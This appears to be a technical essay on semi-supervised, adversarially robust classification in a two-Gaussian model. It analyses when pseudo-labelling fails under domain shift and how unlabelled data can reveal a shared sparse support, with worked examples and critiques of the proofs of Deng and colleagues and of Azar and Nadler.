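A longer v makes pseudo-labels fail. The first classifier learns from finitely many labels, so its weights have a small random component along v. If v is long enough, this component puts almost all of one unlabelled cluster on the positive side and almost all of the other on the negative side. The pseudo-labels then separate v from −v, and the final weights point along v or −v. Since v is perpendicular to μ, the ordinary error on the labelled domain is 50%, and an attack raises it further.

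The table below gives the errors for d = 10,000, σ = 6, ε = 0.5 and a μ of all ones. The entries of v are all the same size, half of them positive and half negative. The calculation assumes unlimited unlabelled inputs and a first classifier with a tilt of median size. It leaves out the offset, since both domains are centred at zero.

| Labels | Entries of v | Relative mean shift | Ordinary error | Robust error |
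|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | ±1 | 0.71 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 16 | ±1 | 0.71 | below 0.001% | 99% |
| 10,000 | ±50 | 0.50 | 48% | over 99.9% |
| 16 | ±50 | 0.50 | 50% | over 99.9% |

Pseudo-labelling works in the first row, which is closest to the printed proof. The second row is perhaps the most worrying, because someone who checked only ordinary accuracy would miss the failure. The 16 labelled examples alone would have given a robust error of 0.6%. Retraining on the unlabelled domain raises it to 99% but leaves the ordinary error negligible. The outcome depends on the tilt, and about 70% of training sets of this size lead to a robust error above 50%.

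Unlabelled data can also harm a classifier through its offset, even when the direction of its weights is right. Suppose the unlabelled domain is the labelled one with 1 added to every coordinate, much as brighter lighting would raise every pixel. Its class means are then 2 and 0 in every coordinate, instead of 1 and −1, and the relative mean shift is 1/2. A first classifier that uses μ and the labelled domain's true midpoint gives the wrong pseudo-label to half of the unlabelled inputs in class −1. The final weights still point along μ, but the final offset moves about two thirds of the way from the true midpoint to the labelled mean of class +1. Ordinary error stays negligible, but an attack with ε = 0.5 defeats almost every input of class +1 and almost none of class −1, so the robust error is 49.7%. Estimating the offset from labelled examples easily repairs this failure.

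Keeping only the first classifier's high-confidence pseudo-labels, a common precaution, would not have helped with the long v. With 16 labels and entries of ±50, a typical unlabelled input lies about half as far from the first classifier's boundary as a typical labelled one, and a still longer v would move it further from the boundary. *C-Score* (2026), which studies learning from contaminated unlabelled data, warns more generally that once unlabelled inputs leave the labelled distribution, confidence can become an unreliable guide to pseudo-label quality, and the errors can become systematic.

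Systematic errors also occur outside the Gaussian model. In experiments on ordinary domain adaptation, *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation* (2021) compared pseudo-labels with true labels in the second domain. The pseudo-labels had almost exactly the same class distribution as the true labels when there was no shift, but when the inputs shifted, they were concentrated in several classes and four others hardly appeared. Errors like these don't cancel when averaged, so more unlabelled data would not remove them.

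### Shifts between 1/4 and 1/2

The third theorem covers shifts below a constant that is at most 1/4 and may be smaller, and the fifth concerns shifts of 1/2 or more. The theorems don't settle the range between, but simple geometry covers much of it in the two-Gaussian model.

If the relative mean shift is c, then μ is 2c‖μ̃‖ away from μ̃, so for c below 1/2 the angle between them is at most arcsin(2c). Let μ have length √d and let σ be of order d^(1/4). With enough labels and unlabelled inputs, the final weights point nearly along μ̃. The margin before an attack is then √d times the cosine of this angle, and the attack reduces it by at most ε√d. As d grows, the robust error goes to zero for every ε below the cosine.

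| Relative mean shift | Largest angle between μ and μ̃ | Pseudo-labels suffice for any ε below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12° | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 30° | 0.87 |
| 0.4 | 53° | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | 64° | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 90° | 0 |

In this model, the attack radius that the method is guaranteed to withstand falls steadily, with no special change at 1/4, and reaches zero at 1/2, where μ̃ can be almost perpendicular to μ.

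The limits in the table can't be raised without further assumptions. Let μ be 1 in every coordinate, and let μ̃ be 5/3 in 80% of the coordinates and −5/3 in the other 20%. The shift is 0.4 and the cosine is 0.6. With d = 10,000 and σ = 6, weights along μ̃ have a robust error of 4.8% for ε = 0.5 and 95% for ε = 0.7. Weights along μ would have a robust error below one in a million in both cases. So whether a shift is tolerable depends on the attack the classifier must withstand.

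The cats and dogs from the first section fall outside this range. With μ = (3, 1.2, 0.5) for the cats and (−2, 1, 3) for the dogs, the relative mean shift is 0.75, or 0.57 if we swap the two kinds of dog. A first classifier with weights μ separates the two kinds of dog fairly well, but retraining on unlimited pseudo-labelled dogs gives weights of roughly (1.8, −0.5, −2.0). On the cats, the retrained classifier has an ordinary error of 8%. Its robust error for ε = 1 is 57%, compared with 3.3% for the classifier that supplied the pseudo-labels, so the dogs are useful only for finding the support.

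## How does a shared support let a dissimilar domain help?

Suppose the labelled domain has μ = (1, 1, 0, …, 0) and the unlabelled domain has μ̃ = (1, −1, 0, …, 0). These vectors are perpendicular, and the relative mean shift is 0.71 however we match the classes, so we can't justify pseudo-labels by the closeness of the means. Even true labels for the second domain wouldn't help, because weights along μ̃ do no better than chance on the labelled domain. But both domains have the same support, coordinates 1 and 2. If we can identify those coordinates from the unlabelled inputs, we only need the labelled examples to estimate two weights instead of d.

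Deng and colleagues propose an algorithm that takes this list from the unlabelled domain and nothing else:

1. Split the unlabelled inputs into two clusters with a method called CHIME, which also estimates how the clusters differ in each coordinate.
2. List the coordinates where the estimated difference is not zero.
3. Delete all other coordinates from the labelled examples.
4. Train on what remains by averaging, with half of the labelled examples for the weights and half for the offset.

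Neither μ̃ nor any pseudo-label enters the final classifier, so the clusters need not correspond to the labelled classes.

### How CHIME finds the coordinates

If we knew which cluster each input came from, we could average each cluster to get its mean. If we knew the means, we could work out which cluster each input probably came from. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between these two calculations. Cai, Ma and Zhang (2019), in *CHIME*, adapted EM to inputs with more coordinates than there are examples. Each round of their method has three steps:

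1. For every input, compute the probability that it came from each cluster, given the current estimates.
2. Re-estimate the share of inputs in each cluster, the two means and the covariance of the noise. Each input counts towards both clusters, in proportion to its probabilities.
3. Re-estimate the discriminant vector β, which holds the weights that best separate the clusters, with a penalty that sets most of its entries to zero.

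If σ = 1 in the unlabelled domain above and the current estimates are correct, β is the difference between the cluster means, (2, −2, 0, …, 0). An input that begins (0.8, −0.3) has the score β·x = 2.2, so the odds that it came from the cluster centred at μ̃ are e^2.2, or about nine to one. Step 2 therefore counts it as 0.9 of an input for that cluster and 0.1 for the other.

When the noise is correlated, the best separating weights are the mean difference multiplied by the inverse of the noise covariance matrix. With more coordinates than inputs, the estimated matrix Σ̂ has no inverse. CHIME gets round this by choosing the β that minimises

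½ β·Σ̂β − β·(μ̂₁ − μ̂₂) + λ‖β‖₁,

where μ̂₁ and μ̂₂ are the estimated cluster means. Without the last term, the minimum would satisfy Σ̂β = μ̂₁ − μ̂₂, which is the usual formula. The last term adds a cost of λ for each unit of absolute weight, so a coordinate gets a nonzero weight only if it improves the separation by more than that cost.

If the noise is independent with variance 1 in every coordinate, this minimisation is soft-thresholding, the same operation that gives the best robust weights. With λ = 0.1, an estimated difference of (1.9, −2.1, 0.08, −0.05) gives β = (1.8, −2.0, 0, 0). The attack radius sets the cut-off for the robust weights, but here the cut-off has to match the error in the estimates.

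That error is large at first, so λ starts large and then shrinks. Each round multiplies λ by a constant below one half and adds a fixed amount of order √(log d/N), to cover the noise that remains even when the estimates are good. Order log N rounds are enough.

Step 1 of the next round uses the sparse β, which keeps the noise in the discarded coordinates out of the cluster probabilities. The version in Deng and colleagues' appendix loses this advantage because it computes the probabilities from the full estimated difference and uses β only at the end, to read off the support. It also omits σ² from the probabilities and reverses a sign. The reversed sign does no harm when the clusters are equally large, because it only swaps their labels in every round. Leaving β out of the probabilities is more serious. The proof relies on the guarantee for CHIME, so anyone applying the theorem should run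 the original method.

With correlated noise, the support of β can differ from the support of the mean difference. Suppose the clusters differ only in coordinate 1, but the noise in coordinate 2 is correlated with the noise in coordinate 1. Coordinate 2 then helps to estimate the noise in coordinate 1 and subtract it, so the best β gives weight to both. Two domains whose mean differences have the same support could therefore still differ in the support of β, if their noise is correlated in different ways. Deng and colleagues assume independent noise of equal size for this theorem, so the two supports are the same.

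### The need for a good start

EM can settle on a wrong answer if it starts from a poor guess. In the opening example, the labelled class means are about the worst starting point. They differ by (2, 2), so the first round scores each input by x₁ + x₂, which has the same distribution in both unlabelled clusters. With unlimited inputs, ordinary EM would never turn towards (1, −1), and the two estimated means would converge to the same point.

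Cai and colleagues' guarantee assumes starting estimates of the means that are within order 1/s of the truth in every coordinate, and a similar condition on the covariance. Hardt and Price's moment-based algorithm provides such estimates if N is large compared with s¹² log d, which is about 10²⁵ inputs for s = 100 and d = 10,000. Cai and colleagues knew of no better rate for mixtures with a general noise covariance. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026), which treats Gaussian clustering as the benchmark for methods that tolerate heavier tails, still points to moment-based starting estimates.

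CHIME needs far less data in practice. In their simulations, Cai and colleagues used 200 inputs and a β with 10 nonzero entries. They started CHIME from k-means, a simple method that repeatedly assigns each input to the nearer of two centres and recomputes the centres. The table gives the average number of errors on 200 test inputs for one of their three noise models, in which a random graph determines the correlations.

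| Method | 100 coordinates | 800 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 43 | 19 |
| Sparse clustering from a Hardt–Price start | 64 | 51 |
| CHIME | 16 | 5 |
| Sparse classifier trained with labels | 7 | 3 |

The initialization with the theoretical guarantee did worse here than plain k-means. Cai and colleagues explain that it relies on finding one coordinate in which the clusters differ strongly, and this model may have no such coordinate.

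The results for CHIME somewhat overstate how well it would work in an unlabelled domain, because Cai and colleagues chose λ by its error on test data with known labels, which such a domain lacks. On gene-expression data from 82 brain tumours, they chose λ without labels, by how well clusterings of different parts of the data agreed. CHIME then assigned two tumours to the wrong subtype, compared with seven for k-means.

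### The theorem and its proof

In their sixth theorem, Deng and colleagues assume that both domains have the same support of size s, and that the class means of the unlabelled data differ by at least order σ√(s log d/N) in every coordinate of that support. Order ε²√s·log d labelled examples then give a robust error of at most 0.1%, plus terms of order 1/n and 1/d.

The proof has four steps:

1. The guarantee for CHIME says that the error in the estimated mean difference, measured as the length of a vector, is at most of order σ√(s log d/N).
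2. The error in any single coordinate can't exceed the length of the whole error vector. If every true difference is larger than the bound, CHIME can't estimate any of them as zero.
3. Deleting the other coordinates leaves a two-Gaussian problem in s dimensions. The class means are as far apart as before, because they agree in every deleted coordinate. The noise and the attack in those coordinates are gone.
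4. The earlier analysis of averaging then applies with s in place of d, so √s replaces √d.

Choosing the coordinates does not use the labelled examples, so their noise is independent of the choice, and step 4 needs no correction for selection.

Step 2 shows that the list includes every useful coordinate, but the proof concludes that the list is exactly right. The error bound allows small nonzero estimates in useless coordinates, so the list may include some of those too. A final cut-off would fix this. If the true difference in every useful coordinate is more than twice the error bound, keeping only the coordinates whose estimated difference exceeds the bound gives exactly the support.

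The first step also needs more justification. The theorem of Cai and colleagues assumes that, with the noise scaled to a fixed size, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of β stays bounded as d grows. Under Deng and colleagues' conditions, this sum grows at least as fast as d^(1/4). They say they adapted the theorem but don't prove that their version holds.

### Which conditions does the theorem need?

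The theorem also assumes the conditions that Deng and colleagues use for nearby domains. Read literally, these include a relative mean shift below 1/4, which would rule out the opening example. The theorem would also have little purpose, because pseudo-labelling needs only a constant number of labels at such small shifts. Deng and colleagues introduce the theorem for domains that are "not so close" by this measure, and recovering the support does not involve comparing μ with μ̃. The limit on the mean shift seems to be an oversight, and we can drop it.

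The borrowed conditions also put the class means order √d apart and allow σ to be as large as order d^(1/4). These conditions suit a mean vector with d nonzero entries. If only s entries are nonzero, each must be very large to put the means that far apart, and the attack has little effect. For example, let d = 10,000, s = 100 and σ = 10, with the class means 200 apart. Every entry in the support is then 10, and a single labelled example, restricted to the support, gives a negligible robust error for ε = 0.5. The theorem still holds, but it requires more labels than necessary.

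The rate √s fits a sparse problem better when σ is of order s^(1/4) and the entries are of order 1, which puts the class means order √s apart. After projection, this is the standard problem from the earlier sections with s in place of d.

### An example with 10,000 coordinates

Let d = 10,000, and let μ have s = 100 entries equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Let σ² = √s = 10 and ε = 0.5. In the unlabelled domain, μ̃ is nonzero in the same 100 coordinates, where its entries are 1 or −1 in any pattern of signs. The attack can reduce each useful entry of μ from 1 to 0.5, so no classifier has a robust error below 5.7%.

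Averaging n labelled examples over all coordinates leaves a stray weight of about 2.5/√n on each of the 9,900 useless ones. The attack uses these weights to lower the margin by about 12,500/√n. The useful coordinates add about 100 to the margin, but the attack removes 50 of that. The average margin under attack is therefore positive only when 12,500/√n is below 50, which requires about 62,000 labels. When the averaging is restricted to the support, two labels are enough.

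| Labelled examples | Robust error, all coordinates | Robust error, support only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.9% | 18% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 8.0% |
| 160 | over 99.9% | 6.3% |
| 62,000 | 50% | 5.7% |

Without the list, averaging would need about 4.9 million labels to reach 8%. This is a weak baseline, because a learner that searches for the support in its own labelled data needs far fewer.

The table sets the offset to zero, its true value here. The algorithm of Deng and colleagues would estimate it from further labelled examples. With 40 labelled examples for the weights and another 40 for the offset, the average robust error on the support is about 10% instead of 8%.

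The number of unlabelled inputs, N, that the list requires depends on how far apart the class means are. The theorem, as stated, requires them to differ by at least σ√(2s log d/N) in each coordinate of the support. The entries of μ̃ are ±1, so the means differ by 2 and N must be at least about 4,600. If the entries were ±½, the means would differ by 1 and N would have to be about 18,000.

These figures are only rough guides, because the condition in the appendix includes an unspecified constant that must be "sufficiently large". The guarantee for CHIME also requires N to be large compared with s² log d, which is 92,000 here, and a provable start requires a far larger N. With a constant of 1, the condition on the start requires an accuracy of 0.01 in every coordinate. This is odd in this example, because estimates that accurate would already distinguish entries of ±1 from zeros without any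 EM.

With 40 labels, each useless coordinate left in the list lowers the average margin under attack by 0.2. About 250 of them, or 2.5% of all the useless ones, would raise the robust error from 8% to 50%. The final cut-off that the proof leaves out is therefore important in practice.

### Reading the support from the variances

When the noise is equally large in every coordinate, we can find the support much more simply, by picking the coordinates in which the unlabelled inputs have the larger variance. The variance is σ² in a useless coordinate and σ² + μ̃ⱼ² in a useful one, because the distance between the clusters adds to the spread. In the example these variances are 10 and 11. Squaring μ̃ⱼ removes its sign, so the pattern of signs makes no difference.

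*Minimax Theory for High-dimensional Gaussian Mixtures with Sparse Mean Separation* (Azizyan, Singh and Wasserman, 2013) uses this as the first stage of a clustering method. The method keeps the coordinates whose sample variance is clearly above the smallest sample variance, then clusters the inputs on those coordinates alone. We need only the first stage to find a shared support, and it requires no initial guess or iteration.

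With 18,000 unlabelled inputs, a sample variance near 10 has a standard error of about 0.1, so keeping the coordinates with a sample variance above 10.5 recovers exactly the 100 useful ones with a probability of about 98%. If σ² is unknown, the cut-off has to be chosen from the data. The rule of Azizyan and colleagues does this, but it is conservative and would need roughly 60,000 inputs here to keep all the useful coordinates. A web search for images could supply either number. The procedure works under the same assumptions about the noise as the theorem of Deng and colleagues, so EM isn't needed to find the support under those assumptions.

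Filtering coordinates by variance fails when the noise differs between them, because a useless coordinate with a lot of noise then looks like a useful one. In the brain-tumour data, Cai and colleagues combined the 20 genes with the largest variances and the 180 with the smallest. CHIME gave nonzero weights to 59 of those 180, so a variance filter could have discarded many informative genes. CHIME can find informative coordinates with low variance because it also uses the covariances between coordinates. In the opening example, coordinates 1 and 2 of the unlabelled inputs have a covariance of −1, which comes entirely from the clusters.

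The cats and dogs from the first section show how much knowing the shared coordinates helps when the domains are far apart. The dogs have μ̃ = (−2, 1, 3) and σ = 1, so their first three coordinates have variances 5, 2 and 10, and the rest have variance 1. If we use the dogs only to find these three coordinates, and enough labelled cats to set the weights, the robust error on the cats is 3.3%, compared with 57% after retraining on pseudo-labelled dogs. Shrinking the weights by ε would reduce the error slightly more, but the algorithm of Deng and colleagues doesn't include this step.

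The third coordinate is also easier to detect from the dogs than from unlabelled cats, because its variance is 10 among the dogs and only 1.25 among the cats. A dissimilar domain can therefore be more useful than the original one for finding the support, provided it separates its own classes more strongly in the coordinates that are hard to detect.

### How many unlabelled inputs must a fast method use?

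The support is harder to find when the class difference is spread over more coordinates. If the distance between the clusters stays fixed while s grows, each μ̃ⱼ² shrinks in proportion to 1/s. The standard error of a sample variance shrinks only as 1/√N, so N has to grow as s² for the useful coordinates to be distinguishable from the rest. Azizyan and colleagues prove that on the order of s² log d inputs are enough for their two-stage method. Their lower bound for any method grows only as s log d, and they conjecture that this many would be enough with unlimited computation.

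*Curse of Heterogeneity* (2018) gives evidence that fast methods can't close this gap, and that they need on the order of s² inputs to recover the support when the distance between the clusters is fixed. *Computational lower bounds in latent models* (2025) extends the theory of such barriers to more than two clusters. For s = 100, s² is 100 times s, so a domain with many weak useful features may need a great many unlabelled inputs even when the support is perfectly shared.

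Labels can also help find the support. In *Semi-Supervised Sparse Gaussian Classification*, Azar and Nadler (2024) study labelled and unlabelled inputs from the same domain. They identify a range of sample sizes in which a method that uses both kinds of data succeeds, while any efficient method that uses only one kind fails, assuming a standard conjecture about computational hardness. The algorithm of Deng and colleagues finds the support from unlabelled inputs alone, so it doesn't use any evidence about the support in the labelled examples. If two domains share a support, one could combine their evidence for each coordinate, although Azar and Nadler's theorem covers only a single domain.

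### The only test of the theorem

Deng and colleagues tested the sparse algorithm in one simulation. They generated Gaussian data with 100 coordinates for both domains, and the class means differed only in the first 10. The sparse algorithm had lower robust error than pseudo-labelling at every attack radius they tried.

They don't report the numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples, the mean vectors or the noise level, so we can't compare the result with the rate in the theorem. A bigger problem is that the competitor is pseudo-labelling, which can be worse than using no unlabelled data when the domains are far apart, so beating it doesn't show that the second domain helped. The simulation would have been more informative if it had included a classifier trained on the same labelled examples without the list, and one that looked for the support in those examples.

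## How much does a shared support save over labelled data alone?

Deng and colleagues compare their sixth theorem with their second and conclude that a shared support reduces the number of labels from order √d to order √s, but the two theorems describe different problems. The second assumes that μ is drawn from N(0, I), so the classes differ in every coordinate and there is no small support to find. The sixth assumes that they differ in only s coordinates. A learner without unlabelled data could also exploit that sparsity, and the second theorem does not show that such a learner needs order √d labels. To see what the second domain contributes, we have to compare a learner who has the list of useful coordinates with one who has only labels but knows that the list is short.

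### A labelled-only learner that expects sparse means

Deng and colleagues don't make this comparison, so the calculation here is new. It uses the example from the last section, where d = 10,000, μ has 100 entries equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, σ² = 10, and ε = 0.5.

Averaging n labelled examples gives 1 in each useful coordinate and 0 in each useless one, plus noise with standard deviation σ/√n. A simple rule is to keep the coordinates whose average exceeds 1/2 in absolute value. The cut-off lies √n/(2σ) standard deviations from both 0 and 1, and the largest of d independent noise values is about √(2 ln d) standard deviations. The rule therefore finds the support once √n/(2σ) exceeds √(2 ln d), which means

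n > 8σ² ln d.

In the example this is about 740 labels, which gives the rule about an 84% chance of recovering exactly the right 100 coordinates. Raising the cut-off to 0.57 gives the same chance with about 590 labels, because there are far more useless coordinates to exclude than useful ones to keep.

A good classifier doesn't need the exact support. Suppose the learner knows that s = 100, keeps the 100 coordinates with the largest averages, and uses those averages as weights. The table compares this learner with one that knows the support.

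| Labelled examples | Useful coordinates among the 100 kept | Robust error, labels only | Robust error, support known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 77% | 8.0% |
| 160 | 81 | 14% | 6.3% |
| 240 | 93 | 8.1% | 6.1% |
| 320 | 98 | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| 740 | 100 | 5.8% | 5.8% |

To reach a robust error of 8%, the labelled-only learner needs about 240 labels, and a learner given the list needs 40. Plain averaging over all coordinates would need 4.9 million. Nearly all of the reduction from 4.9 million to 40 comes from knowing that the means are sparse, which requires no second domain.

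A sixfold saving is still useful. It is not far from √(d/s), which is 10 here, but that is a coincidence of the sizes chosen. If d rises to 100 million and everything else stays the same, √(d/s) rises to 1,000. The labelled-only learner then needs about 480 labels to reach 8%, while the learner with the list still needs 40. The saving grows only from sixfold to twelvefold, in line with ln d, which doubles.

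When a method judges each coordinate separately, it takes about 20 unlabelled inputs to replace one label. The evidence from one example is proportional to the squared ratio of signal to noise. For a labelled example, the signal is 1 and the noise has variance 10, so the squared ratio is 1/10. In unlabelled data, a useful coordinate differs from the others only in its variance, which is 11 instead of 10. The signal is this difference of 1, and the square of a single value has a standard deviation of about 14, so the squared ratio is about 1/200. Replacing 740 labels therefore takes about 15,000 unlabelled inputs.

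The number of unlabelled inputs needed to replace one label depends strongly on the second domain. It would be roughly one if the entries of μ̃ were ±2, and 320 if they were ±½.

### Comparing the two theorems directly

We can compare the label counts in the two theorems if we set aside the difference between dense and sparse means. The second theorem rules out success with fewer than order ε²√d/ln d labels, and the sixth guarantees it with order ε²√s·ln d. The second count is smaller only if s is well below d/(ln d)⁴. If we ignore the unknown constants, this limit is about 27 for d = 1,000,000 and 1.4 for d = 10,000. For d = 3,072, the number of coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image, it is below 1, so no support is small enough.

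With σ² = √s and entries of size 1, as in the example, the labelled-only learner's label count of 8σ² ln d equals 8√s·ln d. For a fixed attack radius, this has the same order as the number of labels that Deng and colleagues require in the sixth theorem, on top of the unlabelled data. Their algorithm does better than its guarantee, as the table shows, but the logarithm in the guarantee is as large as the whole saving.

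The result is similar under the theorem's conditions as stated, with class means order √d apart and σ² of order √d. The nonzero entries then have size of order √(d/s), so the labelled-only rule needs order (s/√d)·ln d labels, which is at most order √s·ln d because s ≤ d. In the earlier example with entries of 10 and σ = 10, about 74 labels are enough to find the support exactly.

### How much information about the support do labels carry?

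Azar and Nadler show that no labelled-only method can remove the logarithm if the aim is to find the exact support. They study labelled and unlabelled inputs from one two-Gaussian domain, in which all nonzero entries of μ have the same size. Their bounds depend on the signal strength λ = ‖μ‖²/σ², which is 10 in the running example.

Their proof makes the learner's task easier by revealing all but one of the useful coordinates. The last one could be any of the remaining d − s + 1, so the learner still lacks ln(d − s + 1) units of information. A labelled example supplies at most λ/(2s) units. Exact recovery therefore needs about

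(2s/λ)·ln(d − s + 1)

labelled examples. With a fraction 1 − δ of that number, every method gets some support wrong with a probability of nearly δ when d is very large. In the running example, the learner lacks 9.2 units and each example supplies at most 0.05, so the bound is 184 labels. The simple rule uses 8σ² ln d, and the bound is essentially 2σ² ln d, so a better method could improve the constant but not the logarithm.

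Finding nearly all of the support is somewhat easier. Azar and Nadler cite a theorem of Donoho and Jin for the case where s grows as d^α. As d grows, a labelled-only learner can find a share of the support approaching 100% only if n exceeds 2(1 − α)(s/λ)·ln d. In the running example, α = 1/2, so the threshold is 92 labels. At this problem size, recovery improves gradually as labels are added, and the learner in the table still has 19 wrong coordinates out of 100 with 160 labels.

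The upper limit on the information from an unlabelled input is the same as for a labelled example if λ is at least 1, and λ times as large if λ is smaller. At λ = 1/4, for example, the limit is a quarter of that for a labelled example. Azar and Nadler also prove a bound for mixed data, using the fact that independent examples together supply no more information than the sum of what they supply separately. A learner with half the labelled examples that the first bound requires and half the unlabelled inputs that the second requires still can't recover the support.

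### What a fast method can extract from unlabelled inputs

The bound for unlabelled inputs is also 184 in the running example, but the method based on variances used 18,000. Part of this gap comes from the limit on computation described in the last section. When λ is fixed, the known methods whose running time grows only as a power of the problem's size need order s² inputs. Azar and Nadler describe order s as enough in principle, apart from logarithms, but the methods that achieve this search through the candidate supports, and there are about 10²⁴² of those when d = 10,000 and s = 100.

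*Computational lower bounds in latent models* explains where the extra factor of s comes from. Before it can cluster the inputs, a fast method has to find the useful coordinates from the weak signal in each coordinate's variance. For two clusters, this takes order s²/λ² inputs. An exhaustive search can try every split of the inputs with every set of coordinates. Under the correct split, the inputs are as informative as labelled ones, so finding the coordinates takes order s/λ inputs. The paper proves that the search succeeds with this many inputs, up to logarithmic factors, when the class difference is spread evenly over the support and the clusters are far enough apart.

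CHIME appears to avoid this barrier, but it needs a good starting point, and the same paper points out that only slow procedures are known to provide one. The Hardt–Price starting point is fast to compute in this sense, but it needs far more than s² inputs.

No one has proved that fast methods must fail below s². The evidence that they do comes from studying tests that compute a polynomial in the data. For many problems of this kind, polynomials of fairly low degree perform as well as the best known fast algorithms, and a standard conjecture holds that if they fail, every fast algorithm fails. Azar and Nadler extend this evidence to data with both labelled and unlabelled examples. They set the number of labelled examples to n = 2β(s/λ)·ln d and let the number of unlabelled examples, N, grow as s^γ/λ², with s growing as d^α. If β is below 1/2 − α and γ is below 2, polynomials of degree up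 to (ln d)² can't reliably distinguish the two-class data from pure noise. If the conjecture is true, a small number of labels therefore doesn't remove the barrier for fast methods.

Above β = 1/2 − α this argument no longer applies, because labelled examples alone are enough to detect that the classes differ. Locating the difference is harder than detecting it, and between the thresholds for detecting and locating it, combining labelled and unlabelled inputs can help.

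### Screening with labels, then searching without them

Azar and Nadler's algorithm, LSPCA (label screening followed by principal component analysis), works as follows:

1. Average the labelled examples of each class and take the difference. Keep the d^(1−b) coordinates where it is largest in absolute value, for a chosen b below β.
2. On those coordinates, find the direction in which the unlabelled inputs vary most. Keep the s coordinates with the largest weights in that direction.
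3. Find the direction of greatest variation again, using only these s coordinates. Use it as the classifier's weights, and use the labelled examples to decide which end belongs to which class.

The first step needs far fewer labels than choosing the final list would. With 200 labelled examples and the values in Azar and Nadler's simulations (d = 100,000, s = 100 and λ = 3), each useful coordinate stands about 2.4 standard deviations above zero in the labelled average. By my calculation, the 100 largest entries would include about 18 useful coordinates, and the 5,300 largest would include about 70. Screening down to 5,300 entries would therefore discard almost 95% of the useless coordinates and about 30% of the useful ones.

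The second step works when the unlabelled inputs greatly outnumber the remaining coordinates, because ordinary principal component analysis then finds the right direction. About d^(1−b) coordinates remain, and N, the number of unlabelled inputs, is of order d^(γα), so b must exceed 1 − γα. It must also be below β so that the first step keeps nearly all useful coordinates as d grows. Some b meets both conditions whenever β exceeds 1 − γα.

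Without unlabelled inputs, β has to exceed 1 − α. Azar and Nadler therefore prove that for α below 1/2 and γ between 1 and 2, their algorithm succeeds in the range

1 − γα < β < 1 − α.

In this range, a method that uses only labelled data can't find the support or classify accurately, and under the conjecture no fast method can do so from the unlabelled inputs alone. LSPCA finds nearly all of the support, and its ordinary error approaches the lowest possible. The unlabelled inputs reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of (1 − α)/(1 − γα).

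For d = 100,000 and s = 100, α is 0.4. The next table applies the formulas with λ = 3. The label counts are asymptotic thresholds, and the third column leaves out an unspecified constant and the dependence on λ.

| γ | Labels needed | Unlabelled inputs, order s^γ | Saving in labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| no unlabelled inputs | 460 | none | none |
| 1.25 | 384 | 316 | 1.2 times |
| 1.5 | 307 | 1,000 | 1.5 times |
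| 1.75 | 230 | 3,162 | 2 times |
| 1.9 | 184 | 6,310 | 2.5 times |

Once γ reaches 2, fast methods can find the support from the unlabelled inputs alone. Below 2, the saving is a constant factor that depends on how sparse the problem is. It can be large only when α is close to 1/2, where s is close to √d. For a much sparser problem with α = 0.1, the saving is only about 10% of the labels even at γ = 1.9.

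Azar and Nadler conjecture that no fast method succeeds when β lies between 1/2 − α and 1 − γα. If they are right, LSPCA uses as few labels as any fast method can, to leading order.

### The simulations

Azar and Nadler averaged their simulation results over 50 random data sets. The best possible classifier has an ordinary error of 4.2% at these settings. They fixed the number of labelled examples at 200, then varied the number of unlabelled inputs. The 200 labelled examples correspond to β = 0.26, less than half of the 0.6 that labelled data alone would require. The competing methods included a labelled-only rule that keeps the s largest entries, two methods that ignore the labels, and self-training, which uses pseudo-labels.

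LSPCA and a variant that uses sparse principal component analysis for the second step came close to the best possible error. The labelled-only and unlabelled-only methods had much higher errors. The sparse variant found the support most accurately, except when there were few unlabelled inputs. In a second experiment, with 1,000 unlabelled inputs and a varying number of labels, the unlabelled inputs again improved both support recovery and accuracy considerably.

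The labelled-only rule is a strong baseline because it is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the support from labelled data. Some of the settings would be hard to reproduce in practice, though, because Azar and Nadler gave every method the value of s and set the screening level using the α, β and γ from the theorem.

### If the domains share only the support

Azar and Nadler assume a single domain and measure ordinary error. What follows about two domains is inference from their proofs.

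The first step of LSPCA carries over unchanged, since it uses only labelled examples. The second step also carries over if the noise in the unlabelled domain is equally large in every coordinate. The direction of greatest variation is then μ̃ instead of μ, but both vectors are nonzero in the same places. The relevant signal strength becomes ‖μ̃‖²/σ̃², where σ̃ is the noise level of the unlabelled domain. The nonzero entries of μ̃ must be reasonably similar in size, because the method would miss a useful coordinate in which the unlabelled classes barely differ.

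The third step fails because it would give the classifier weights along μ̃. It can be replaced by averaging the labelled examples on the chosen coordinates, as Deng and colleagues do, which needs few further labels. With n = 2β(s/λ)·ln d, the squared signal in each useful coordinate is 2β ln d times the noise variance, a ratio of about 6 for the 200 labels in the simulations. If all 100 useful coordinates were known, the resulting weights would have a cosine of about 0.93 with μ. Fresh labelled examples would be safer for computing the weights, since useless coordinates that survive the first step do so partly because their noise in the labelled examples used there was large.

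The bound for mixed data also applies to two domains with a common support, because Azar and Nadler first prove it for any two independent sources of evidence about the same hidden object. Every algorithm therefore needs enough total information from the two domains.

Robust error also depends on how the attack radius ε compares with the entries of μ. Azar and Nadler hold λ fixed while s grows, so these entries shrink and an attack of any fixed size eventually cancels them all. In the simulations, each nonzero entry is about 0.17 with σ = 1. An attack radius half that size would raise the lowest possible error from 4.2% to 19%, and above 0.17 no classifier could do better than chance. If ε shrinks in proportion to the entries, finding nearly all of the support should be enough, because the useless coordinates left on the list would be few compared with s and attacking them would raise the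 error only slightly.

### Dense means leave nothing to select

For a mean vector without sparse structure, the combination has much less to offer even within one domain. Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues (2023), in *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?*, analyse the two-Gaussian model with an arbitrary μ of known length. Let r = ‖μ‖/σ, so that r² is the λ used above. They study the excess error, which is how far a classifier's ordinary error lies above the lowest possible. When there is enough data, and apart from constants, logarithms and a common factor that depends on r, the best achievable excess error is

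- d/(rn) from labelled examples alone;
- d/(r³N) from unlabelled inputs, with just enough labels to tell the two classes apart;
- d/(rn + r³N) from both together.

The denominator in the last expression is the sum of the other two denominators, so it is at most twice the larger one. In terms of rates, a method that uses only the better source does as well as any method that combines both. Țifrea and colleagues prove that such a switching method is optimal up to constants and logarithmic factors.

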